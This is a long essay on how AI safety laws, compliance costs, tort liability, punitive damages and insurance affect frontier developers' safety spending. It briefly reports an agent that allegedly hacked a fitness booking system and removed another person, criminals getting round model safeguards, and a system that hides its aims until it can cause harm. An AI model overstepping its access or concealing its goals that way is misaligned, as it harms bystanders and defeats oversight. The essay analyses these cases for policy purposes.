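Legally required testing and reporting can reduce voluntary safety research by using the same money and people. Money matters little while a company has enough of it, as the illustrative model showed, but even a rich company can be short of people. If a law requires an assessment of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company will probably assign it to the people who already study that question. The assessment then takes time away from their research, except where it requires work they would have done anyway.

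A legal duty can also set a minimum for safety work. Suppose the law requires tests that cost $20 million. A company that had planned to spend $5 million on them must now spend $15 million more. A company already spending $30 million on such tests need not change anything, although its finance department may question the extra $10 million. Because rivals must meet the same minimum, the required tests no longer put a careful company at a disadvantage. But legislators can specify a known test much more easily than an open research question, so a legal minimum protects routine testing better than it protects research.

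Finally, a legal duty can give safety staff more authority. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that SB 53 requires developers to publish a report, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, before releasing a frontier model. They must also set up confidential channels for employees to report safety concerns, and the law protects employees who use them. If a product manager wants to release a model before the tests are finished, such a law lets the head of testing do more than object. They can point out that the company has to publish the results and that everyone will see if the assessment is incomplete. This helps most with work that contributes to the report, and much less with research on scheming.

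*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually favours light regulation, warns that the state's RAISE Act risks putting compliance ahead of actual safety. This amounts to predicting that the first of these effects will outweigh the other two. AEI supports the prediction with an estimate of the hours compliance would take, but the estimate does not show that companies would take those hours from safety research.

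The studies of injuries and airlines offer some indirect evidence. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more debt have more injuries. This seems to contradict an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which found that such companies had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. The earlier study was small and did not follow the same workplaces over time, so it may be wrong. But Cohn and Wardlaw also suggest that a company short of money may cut the safety measures that inspectors don't check. If so, companies would keep the safety measures the law requires and cut others, which at an AI company would include much of its safety research.

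Rose found that large airlines stayed equally safe in good and bad financial years. If FAA supervision was the reason, legal duties can stop a shortage of money from reducing safety. But Rose couldn't test this explanation against the alternative that large airlines had easier access to money.

A direct test would compare safety research before and after a new legal duty took effect, at companies subject to it and at similar companies that were not. This is difficult for frontier AI because there are few developers and the same laws apply to most of them. Regular figures like Anthropic's on computing power for safety work would at least show whether research fell when a new duty took effect, provided they separated research from the tests the law requires.

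### What the rules cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs. It covers the European Parliament's proposed draft of the European Union's AI Act, the strictest version then under discussion. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, added up three costs for each new model: extra tests by the company's own staff, tests by outsiders, and documentation and quality management.

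| Cost | Smaller model (10²⁴ operations) | Largest model (10²⁶ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside tests | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

*The Future Society's estimates for one model. Operations are the calculations used in training. The totals in euros are our sums.*

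Some assumptions raise the total. For example, the estimate uses San Francisco salaries and assumes that the model fails its first outside test and has to take another. Other assumptions lower it. The Future Society counted only work that companies weren't already doing, and it based the cost of internal tests on salaries, leaving out computing power. It also couldn't check its figures against a model of the largest size, because none existed in 2023.

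The EU later adopted different rules, along with a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk, meaning the most powerful ones. In *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk argue that the rules reflect what many companies already do. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged even the heaviest requirements of an earlier draft mostly feasible for big companies. If they are right, the code adds little to a frontier developer's costs, and for the same reason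 adds little safety work at companies that were already careful.

The think tank AEI had several language models read a version of New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers later amended, and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with it. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At our assumed rate of $500 an hour, that is $0.5 million to $1.4 million. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls estimates of compliance costs notoriously unreliable and offers language models as an alternative, but language models also lack records of actual compliance costs.

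California's SB 53 requires much the same work. A fiscal analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, but these don't show what a developer would spend. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that developers have 15 days to report a safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York, where they must also register with the state. A developer could use one reporting process for both states by meeting the shorter deadline. New York's regulators can also write further rules, so costs there may rise.

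*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the laws in all three states share core priorities with international rules, so a developer can probably reuse much of its compliance work. But Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, which are an additional cost. The Future Society's highest figure for outside tests was about €410,000, and an audit of a whole company could cost much more. A deliberately high guess is 100 times that figure, or about $47 million.

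Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was reportedly about the same.

| Rule | Cost | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft of 2023, for ten of the largest models | $16 million | 0.02% |
| RAISE Act, first year | up to $1.4 million | 0.002% |
| Illinois audit, at 100 times the cost of outside tests | $47 million | 0.07% |

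*Compliance costs compared with a frontier developer's yearly revenue. The audit cost is a guess, and we converted euros at $1.15.*

Even if all of these figures were ten times too low, the total would be less than 1% of revenue. Compliance on this scale could not cause a shortage of money at Anthropic or OpenAI. It takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue, because some of the costs are the same for every developer. A company with revenue of $50 million that trained one smaller model would spend about 2% of its revenue on the items in The Future Society's list.

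The demand for specialists could be a bigger problem than the financial cost. The Future Society assumed that each model would need two research scientists or professional testers for three to five months, along with three legal and operations staff. Ten models a year would take up the equivalent of five to nine full-time researchers. That would hardly matter to a company with several hundred safety researchers, but a team of 20 would lose a quarter or more of its time unless the company hired replacements.

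None of these estimates includes the cost of delay. By the earlier illustrative calculation, each week's delay to a new model would cost Anthropic about $260 million, more than 150 times The Future Society's highest estimate for a model. A developer can avoid most of that cost by testing while it prepares the release, but only if the tests find nothing that needs fixing. Managers could therefore save much more on compliance by speeding up tests than by cutting compliance staff.

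## What developers can be made to pay for today

By the estimates above, complying with safety laws costs a large AI developer tens of millions of dollars a year at most. A serious accident could do billions of dollars of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit ought to affect the developer's budget much more. How much more depends on what the victims could prove and how much the developer could pay.

Anthropic's prospectus describes an event that could have led to such a lawsuit. In September 2025, according to NDTV Profit, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, and a few of the attempts succeeded.

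Suppose a later attack goes much further. Criminals get around the safeguards on a developer's model and use it to disable the computers of 200 American hospitals. The hospitals lose $3 billion through damaged equipment and the income it would have brought in. Patients whose treatment comes too late suffer harm worth $1 billion, and other businesses that depend on the hospitals lose $6 billion in sales. The police never find the criminals, so the victims sue the developer. (All the amounts are invented.)

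### The case for negligence

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), American negligence law already applies to AI developers. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it protects the patients and the hospitals even if they never bought anything from the developer.

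The other businesses are in a weaker position because they lost only money. American courts often reject negligence claims for lost income when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away. A court that followed this rule would exclude $6 billion of the $10 billion without considering the developer's conduct. The hospitals might also have to argue that erased data counts as damaged property.

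The remaining victims must show that the developer was careless. Courts look at what other companies do, but a company can follow common practice and still be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 tugboat case. Few tugs carried a working radio receiver at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The hospitals could likewise argue that a $5 million monitoring system would have caught the attack, even if no rival had one.

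Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards already have some legal force because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. A developer's own safety policy could also be used against it if the developer promised a test and then skipped it.

Internal safety research can also become evidence against the developer. If its researchers had written a memo about how easily people could get around the safeguards, the hospitals' lawyers would want to show it to the jury. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that companies may therefore avoid investigating or documenting their risks. In the illustrative model, this legal risk raises λ, the real cost of a dollar of safety research. A law that required the research, or counted it as evidence of care, would reduce the problem.

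### Causation and the criminals

The victims must next show that the developer's carelessness caused their losses. They may not know which model the criminals used. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that AI was involved. The developer may have records of the criminals' activity, but the victims need enough evidence to start a lawsuit before they can demand those records.

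Even with those records, the developer could argue that better safeguards would have made no difference, because the criminals would have switched to a rival's model or one they could download for free. This defence gets stronger as more companies release capable models, and one developer's poor safeguards can make it harder to hold another liable.

The developer can also blame the criminals who misuse its AI. A company is usually not liable for harm from someone else's crime if it could not have foreseen the crime. AI companies would find that difficult to argue, since they regularly warn about such crimes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's prospectus on hackers who have already used AI to find vulnerabilities and create malware. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that people may get around its safeguards, or that it may disable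 them by accident.

Foreseeability may not be enough to establish liability, however. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such lawsuits would harm society or be too hard to manage. Other states have treated gun manufacturers differently. Van der Merwe and his co-authors expect states to disagree similarly about AI, so the hospitals might win in one state and lose in another.

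If the victims win, the court may still have to divide responsibility. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's developer, the cloud provider, the company that customised an AI agent and the user who gave it the task as possible defendants. It describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A court could reasonably blame the user, the developer or the company that gave the agent its tools.

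In the hospital case, a jury might assign 80% of the blame to the criminals and 20% to the developer. Some states would still let the victims collect the whole $4 billion from the developer, while others would limit them to $0.8 billion.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. But courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they usually don't apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer once it has sold a dangerous object. The manufacturer rule is less of an obstacle if the criminals used the model over the internet, because the model was still running on computers the developer controlled.

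The victims could instead claim that the model was a defective product. When van der Merwe and his co-authors reviewed the law in 2024, courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Families who have sued AI companies over their chatbots are now testing that rule. Even if courts accept that a model is a product, plaintiffs might still have to prove carelessness, because in many states product liability includes tests that closely resemble negligence.

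Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, argues in a 2026 law review article that negligence suits these models better than the alternatives because it is flexible enough for systems with many uses and takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. Its drawback for safety research, as Weil pointed out, is that it rewards only established precautions.

### What the lawsuit is worth in advance

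A developer setting its safety budget has to estimate its chances of losing such a case. The following chances are invented, and each applies only if the victims succeeded at the previous step.

| What the victims must establish | Chance of success | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the court will consider | – | $4 billion |
| The criminals used this developer's model | 50% | $2 billion |
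| The developer can be liable despite the crime | 60% | $1.2 billion |
| The developer was careless | 50% | $0.6 billion |
| More care would have prevented the harm | 50% | $0.3 billion |

*How uncertainty reduces expected damages in the hospital case. We assume that the developer would owe the full $4 billion if it lost.*

The attack causes $10 billion in harm, but the developer expects to pay only $0.3 billion. The victims have a fairly good chance of passing each of the four steps, but only a 7.5% chance of passing all of them.

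The same uncertainty would greatly reduce the safety budget in the illustrative model. A company certain to owe $200 billion after an accident spends $1.15 billion a year on safety. If the company has a 7.5% chance of having to pay, it treats those damages as $15 billion and spends $0.48 billion a year. That is only $0.13 billion more than it would spend with no liability.

Delay reduces the incentive further. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that a tort case can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year values damages due in eight years at less than half their amount. But a long lawsuit is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that wins, which gives companies another reason to avoid accidents. Most viable claims are settled, so courts get few chances to resolve the open legal questions about AI.

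### State laws on frontier AI

The new state laws do little to change accident victims' negligence lawsuits against AI developers. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets victims sue over a violation, and neither protects developers from an ordinary negligence claim.

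The laws can still help victims indirectly. Courts often treat a violation of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. That argument may be hard to make about a missing report, since publishing it might not have stopped the attack. Published reports could be more useful as evidence. If a developer's framework promises to test whether people can get around its safeguards, the hospitals can ask whether the developer ran those tests. The audits under Illinois's SB 315 could provide similar evidence, although a favorable audit would help the developer.

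Obeying the rules doesn't normally protect a company from negligence claims, but some lawmakers have proposed that it should. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their models. In the hospital case, a certified developer might have avoided the argument about whether $5 million for monitoring was reasonable.

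Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, sees a conflict of interest in this type of scheme, because developers would pay the organisations that certify them. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem. Certifiers would also need access to private systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so a supposedly market-based scheme would require a good deal of government enforcement. Stout prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks on customers who want access to the most dangerous capabilities.

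Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry instead that if certification protects developers from lawsuits, developers will have less reason to do more than the certificate requires, and safety methods may stop improving. This matters especially for safety research, which is supposed to find methods that no certifier requires yet.

Illinois considered broader protection in another bill, SB 3444. OpenAI supported the bill at first. According to X-Risk Daily (2026), the company withdrew its support in written testimony on 12 May 2026 and backed mandatory outside audits instead.

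### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills would change liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. The bill would settle whether a model is a product, but the hospitals would still have to prove that a defect caused their losses.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish certain information about its models, and the protection would not cover reckless conduct. A patient harmed by a doctor's AI software might lose a claim against the software's developer, but the victims of the hospital attack would not, because the criminals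 weren't professionals serving clients. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first.

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could have a greater effect than either bill because most tort law is state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump tried again in December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and his advisers to draft legislation overriding them. Congress could abolish negligence claims, which the executive order can't do. The hospitals could still sue if Congress overrode only state rules on testing and reporting, but not if it also overrode state liability for harm from AI without replacing it.

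### The same attack in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, which is still an open question in most American states. The directive makes developers strictly liable for harm from defective models. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

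The directive also makes such cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer owes the same amount even if a third party helped cause the harm. Injured patients could therefore have a better chance in Europe, though they would have to persuade a court that weak safeguards against criminals made the model defective.

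The hospitals could not claim under the directive, because it compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. In the hypothetical attack, it would cover only the patients' $1 billion. Unlike the old directive, it doesn't let member states cap total damages, but it excludes most of the losses from an attack on businesses.

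The hospitals would have to rely on each country's negligence rules. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for them to get evidence and prove causation, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

### Damages larger than the company

So far, we have assumed that the developer can pay whatever it owes. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Dean Ball's hypothetical example of a much larger cyberattack, where the developer can't. Ball advised the White House on AI policy in 2025 and wrote the example before he took a job at OpenAI in June 2026. In it, someone uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion in damage when Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. The company would go bankrupt long before it paid the full amount. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophes if doing so costs them money now.

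Lawfare, a website on law and national security, puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a company worth $800 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm on the scale of Katrina, and the same chance of causing harm on the scale of the pandemic.

| Harm | Most the company can pay | Expected harm | Expected damages |
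|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $125 billion | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| $800 billion | $800 billion | $80 million | $80 million |
| $5 trillion (Ball's cyberattack) | $800 billion | $500 million | $80 million |
| $16 trillion (the pandemic) | $800 billion | $1.6 billion | $80 million |

*Expected damages for a company worth $800 billion, if it is certain to be held liable.*

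Once the harm exceeds $800 billion, the expected damages stop rising. A developer would therefore have no financial reason to choose a precaution against a $16 trillion disaster over an equally effective one against an $800 billion disaster.

Baker thinks "little incentive" goes too far, since the owners of an $800 billion company have a lot to lose. But he puts the limit on their losses at $400 billion, because much of the company's value is goodwill that would disappear in a crisis. If Ball's cyberattack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the company's expected loss is $40 million, compared with $500 million for society.

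Baker's model of safety spending has the same form as the illustrative model above. The company spends $13.3 million, which reduces its own expected loss from $40 million to $8.7 million. By our calculation, society still faces an expected loss of about $109 million (Baker gives $122 million). Spending $35.2 million would reduce society's loss to $8.7 million, but the company would pay for the extra precautions and get almost none of the benefit.

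### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed companies in this position in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Under strict liability, a company worth less than the harm it could do chooses its precautions as if the harm were no larger than its own assets. In the notation of the illustrative model, if the harm is H and the company's assets are A, it minimises

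s + p₀·e^(−s/k) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) means whichever is smaller. For simplicity, we leave out lost business and look only at damages.

With the earlier numbers, a company worth $800 billion spends $1.73 billion a year on safety and leaves a 0.06% annual risk of a $5 trillion disaster. If it could pay for all of the harm, it would spend $2.65 billion and reduce the risk to 0.01%. The extra $0.9 billion would prevent $2.6 billion of expected harm a year.

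Shavell found that a negligence rule can work better than strict liability here. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care avoids all of its expected damages, whereas under strict liability each extra precaution only reduces them a little.

Suppose a court required the full $2.65 billion of safety spending. A careless company worth $800 billion would spend $1.73 billion and face another $0.5 billion in expected damages. Its total of $2.23 billion would still be less than the cost of meeting the standard. A company worth more than about $1.84 trillion would choose to meet the standard, even though it could pay only 37% of the harm. Estimates of Anthropic's value before its shares began trading ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which includes values below and above that threshold.

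Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows how much care is enough and can tell whether the company took it. Courts rely heavily on established practice, and there isn't much of it for research on scheming. If a court required only $1.5 billion of spending, the company would spend exactly that and leave a 0.1% risk, which is worse than under strict liability.

Some companies make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Shipowners have long held each oil tanker in a separate company so that the victims of a spill can't easily claim against the rest of the fleet. An AI developer could similarly put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes let victims claim from the parent company.

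### What the victims could collect

A court can't compensate victims out of a company's market value, because that value depends mostly on the future profits investors expect, and those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe. Anthropic's cash in September 2026 and the proceeds of its IPO totaled about $213 billion. That would cover the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but only 4% of the damage from the cyberattack Ball describes.

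The victims might also have to share the money with Anthropic's computing suppliers, to whom it had committed about $895 billion. If the company went bankrupt and the suppliers claimed the full amount on the same terms as the victims, the cash would cover less than 4 cents of each dollar owed. The suppliers would probably have to accept less than the full amount because they could sell the computing power to someone else. But any suppliers with a security interest in particular assets could be paid from those assets first.

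Courts may also limit damages before a company runs out of money. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous or indeterminate bill unfair.

### Harm that nobody can sue over

In his interview with Filan, Weil describes some harms as "practically non-compensable", meaning that the victims could never sue or collect damages. Human extinction is the clearest example, since it would leave no claimants and no courts. A disaster that people survived would also be non-compensable if it destroyed the legal system. Expected damages for these harms are zero, although a developer's leaders would still have strong personal reasons to avoid them.

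Weil includes disasters that the legal system would survive but no company could pay for. If a court awarded a hypothetical $5 million for each death, a million deaths would cost $5 trillion, as much as Ball's cyberattack. The victims' families could sue, but most would get very little.

Other harms are hard to turn into a legal claim. If AI-generated lies changed the result of an election, millions of voters would be worse off, but few could show an injury or damaged property. Harm spread thinly over many people in many states is also hard to sue over, because each victim has too little at stake to pay for a lawsuit.

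### Limits on punitive damages

Punitive damages can't solve the problem after a catastrophe, because a company that can't pay compensation can't pay a penalty either. They could be more useful after a near miss, when the company still has money, but the US Supreme Court has limited them in ways that make them poorly suited to such cases.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Some states set lower limits by law. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court said that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. A jury may consider harm the claimant could have suffered, but that doesn't allow it to make the company pay for the danger to everyone else.

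Suppose the developer stops the hospital attack early, after one hospital has lost $2 million. Punitive damages of nine times that loss would be $18 million. If the incident revealed a 1% chance of Ball's cyberattack, the expected harm to society would be $50 billion, almost 3,000 times the punitive damages. Weil's proposal for near misses would have to overcome this limit on punitive damages, probably through new legislation that would face a challenge in court.

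### Insurance

Insurance could increase the amount available to victims, and an insurer that charged careless developers more would give them a reason to improve. But Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm from its models and that it might not have enough insurance. According to CBS News, the company said the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

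A company that a large claim would bankrupt has little reason to buy insurance worth more than its assets. Shavell pointed out that the cover above that value pays for damages the company would otherwise never have paid. The company pays the premium, but most of the benefit goes to the victims.

Insurers have their own reason to be careful, because one AI failure could lead many clients to claim at once. If an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a year, it can plan to pay about $10 million in an average year. If all the clients use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer could owe $10 billion. Insurers also have little past data for estimating how likely that is.

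Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI.

Specialist policies cover some of what other insurance excludes. Since 2018, Munich Re, a German insurer, has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover for AI failures through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. These policies are much better suited to a business whose chatbot gives bad advice than to a developer whose model could disable hundreds of hospitals. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional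 insurance can't handle the extreme risks of frontier AI and proposes having investors fund the cover instead.

Little public information exists about frontier developers' insurance coverage. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source said the true figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. $300 million would cover 7.5% of the $4 billion at stake in the hospital case and 0.006% of the damage in Ball's example.

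## Ways to charge developers for catastrophic risk

A company can't pay more than it owns, so current law gives developers little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters their systems could cause. Several researchers have proposed ways to charge for those disasters anyway. Under their schemes, a developer might pay extra after a small accident, buy insurance, cover a rival's debts, join a pool like the one for nuclear power, or pay before anyone gets hurt.

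### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages that would "pull forward" the cost of disasters nobody could pay for, by charging the developer after a small accident, when it still has money. A developer would be strictly liable for ordinary accidents. If an accident suggested that the system could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add a charge for that risk and award the money to the accident's victims. The victims wouldn't have to show malice or recklessness, as claimants usually must today.

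In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's share, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm (probability times size) from disasters for which victims could never sue or collect damages. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is the total harm the developer could expect to cause in accidents small enough for it to pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It is 1 if measures that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the smaller accidents.

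Suppose a system causes equal losses by deceiving patients and by miscalculating their travel expenses, with an EP of 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the miscalculation. The average EP is 0.6, so the deceived patients receive 1.67 times the basic share and those with miscalculated expenses receive 0.33 times. The deceived patients receive five times as much per dollar of loss because the deception reveals more about the danger.

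The following simplified case has only one kind of accident, so EP and EA are equal. The system has a 1% chance of an accident the developer can pay for, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $50 million. A court can charge for it only if the smaller accident happens, so it has to charge 100 times as much each time:

0.00001 × $5 trillion ÷ 0.01 = $5 billion

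The developer pays this on top of the victims' losses. On average it pays 1% of $5 billion, which is the same $50 million.

If the developer halves the chance of the catastrophe, the charge falls to $2.5 billion and the developer's average payment falls from $50 million to $25 million. If it halves only the chance of the smaller accident, the charge rises to $10 billion and the average payment stays at $50 million. Weil points out that a developer can therefore reduce its average punitive damages only by making a catastrophe less likely, unless it eliminates the smaller accidents altogether.

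As near misses become rarer, the charge for each one grows until the developer can't pay it. A $5 trillion catastrophe would cost about 23 times Anthropic's $213 billion in cash and IPO proceeds. A court could collect the full charge from a developer with that much money only if near misses were at least 23 times as likely as the catastrophe. In the simplified case they are 1,000 times as likely, so the scheme works. But a system that hid its aims until it could do real damage might never cause a near miss. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few near misses, though he sees no strong reason to think they will be rare.

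Another difficulty is that the punitive damages in Weil's clinical trial example, described earlier, would match the expected harm only if the accident in the trial was certain to happen. He supposes that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages, for a total of $2 billion. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

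The formula avoids this if CT means the harm expected in advance, as Weil defines it. But he also says courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did. In the simplified case, the charge would be $5 billion under one measure and $50 million under the other, so a law based on the formula would have to specify which to use.

In the illustrative model, if courts charged the full amount under the scheme, a company worth $800 billion would raise its yearly safety spending from $1.73 billion to $2.65 billion. That is the amount it would spend if it could pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe in full.

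### Who would estimate the chance of a catastrophe

To estimate the risk, which the simplified case sets at 1 in 100,000, Weil would start with tests by outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. For each way a system could cause a catastrophe, the evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if capable. For example, if there is a 1% chance that a model can disable a national power grid and a 0.1% chance that it would try if it could, the combined risk is 1 in 100,000. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum estimate of the total, since evaluators will miss some routes.

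The jury would then decide what risk a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system. Weil says the accident can help evaluators decide which dangers to examine, but that they shouldn't raise their estimates because it happened. He also argues that juries are in a better position than regulators because the system has already failed in a revealing way. His rule weakens that argument, because juries could use the failure only to decide which dangers to examine.

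Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise these estimates and reach very different answers. If one expert puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the charge in the simplified case is either $50 billion or $0.5 billion. Trout suspects that companies facing such unpredictable damages would rather pay for good lawyers than for safety. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk, even if unwritten, because otherwise nobody could decide which precautions are worth their cost.

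The illustrative model gives some support to Weil on this point. In the model, safety spending grows much more slowly than damages, so even a large error in the damages causes only a moderate error in the safety budget.

| Charge for a $5 trillion catastrophe | Yearly safety spending | Yearly cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.35 billion | $48 billion |
| Ten times too low | $1.55 billion | $3.0 billion |
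| Correct | $2.65 billion | – |
| Ten times too high | $3.80 billion | $0.7 billion |

*Results of the illustrative model. The cost of the error is the increase in safety spending and expected losses together, compared with a correct charge.*

In the model, a charge ten times too low still prevents most of the loss that would result from having no charge. But the model makes high charges look better than they are, because it leaves out the useful systems that a developer might abandon if courts overcharged it.

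The constitutional problem is harder to answer. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the victims' losses, far more than the Supreme Court usually allows. Trout adds that nobody has used punitive damages to charge for a disaster that didn't happen. Weil concedes that courts have been reluctant to award high multiples, but says that some precedents allow them. He prefers legislation to gradual change by judges, because developers would then know what they could owe before training a system. But legislation can't override the Constitution, so this part of the scheme would remain uncertain until the courts ruled.

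### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. One reason is that executives who are sure their system is safe may ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but they would find it harder to ignore an insurance bill. The developer pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays accident victims up to the policy's limit. If the insurer bases the premium on the developer's risk, safety work makes the insurance cheaper.

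Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes insurance policies of at least $2 billion for the few frontier developers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, which didn't fund the research.) Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects smaller policies of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost about 6 to 10% of their limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, and a developer that halved its risk could save up to $100 million a year if the insurer recognised the improvement.

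However, $2 billion is only 0.04% of the damage from a $5 trillion catastrophe. A company worth $800 billion could pay $2 billion without insurance, so the policy mostly covers damages the company would have paid anyway. Insurance on this scale increases safety spending mainly if the insurer judges the risk better than the company's executives do, or requires precautions they wouldn't have taken.

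In the illustrative model, executives who believe the starting risk is 0.5% rather than 2% spend nothing on safety. An insurer that knew the true risk could correct this mistake through its premiums. If it charged only the expected loss, the policy would have to cover more than $12.5 billion before the company had a reason to spend anything on safety. If it charged five times the expected loss, a premium of 10% in this case, that threshold would fall to $2.5 billion.

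Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each claim and refusing to cover those who don't take particular precautions. They sometimes fund safety research too. Trout concludes that whether these efforts outweigh the moral hazard depends on the law, the risk and the insurance market.

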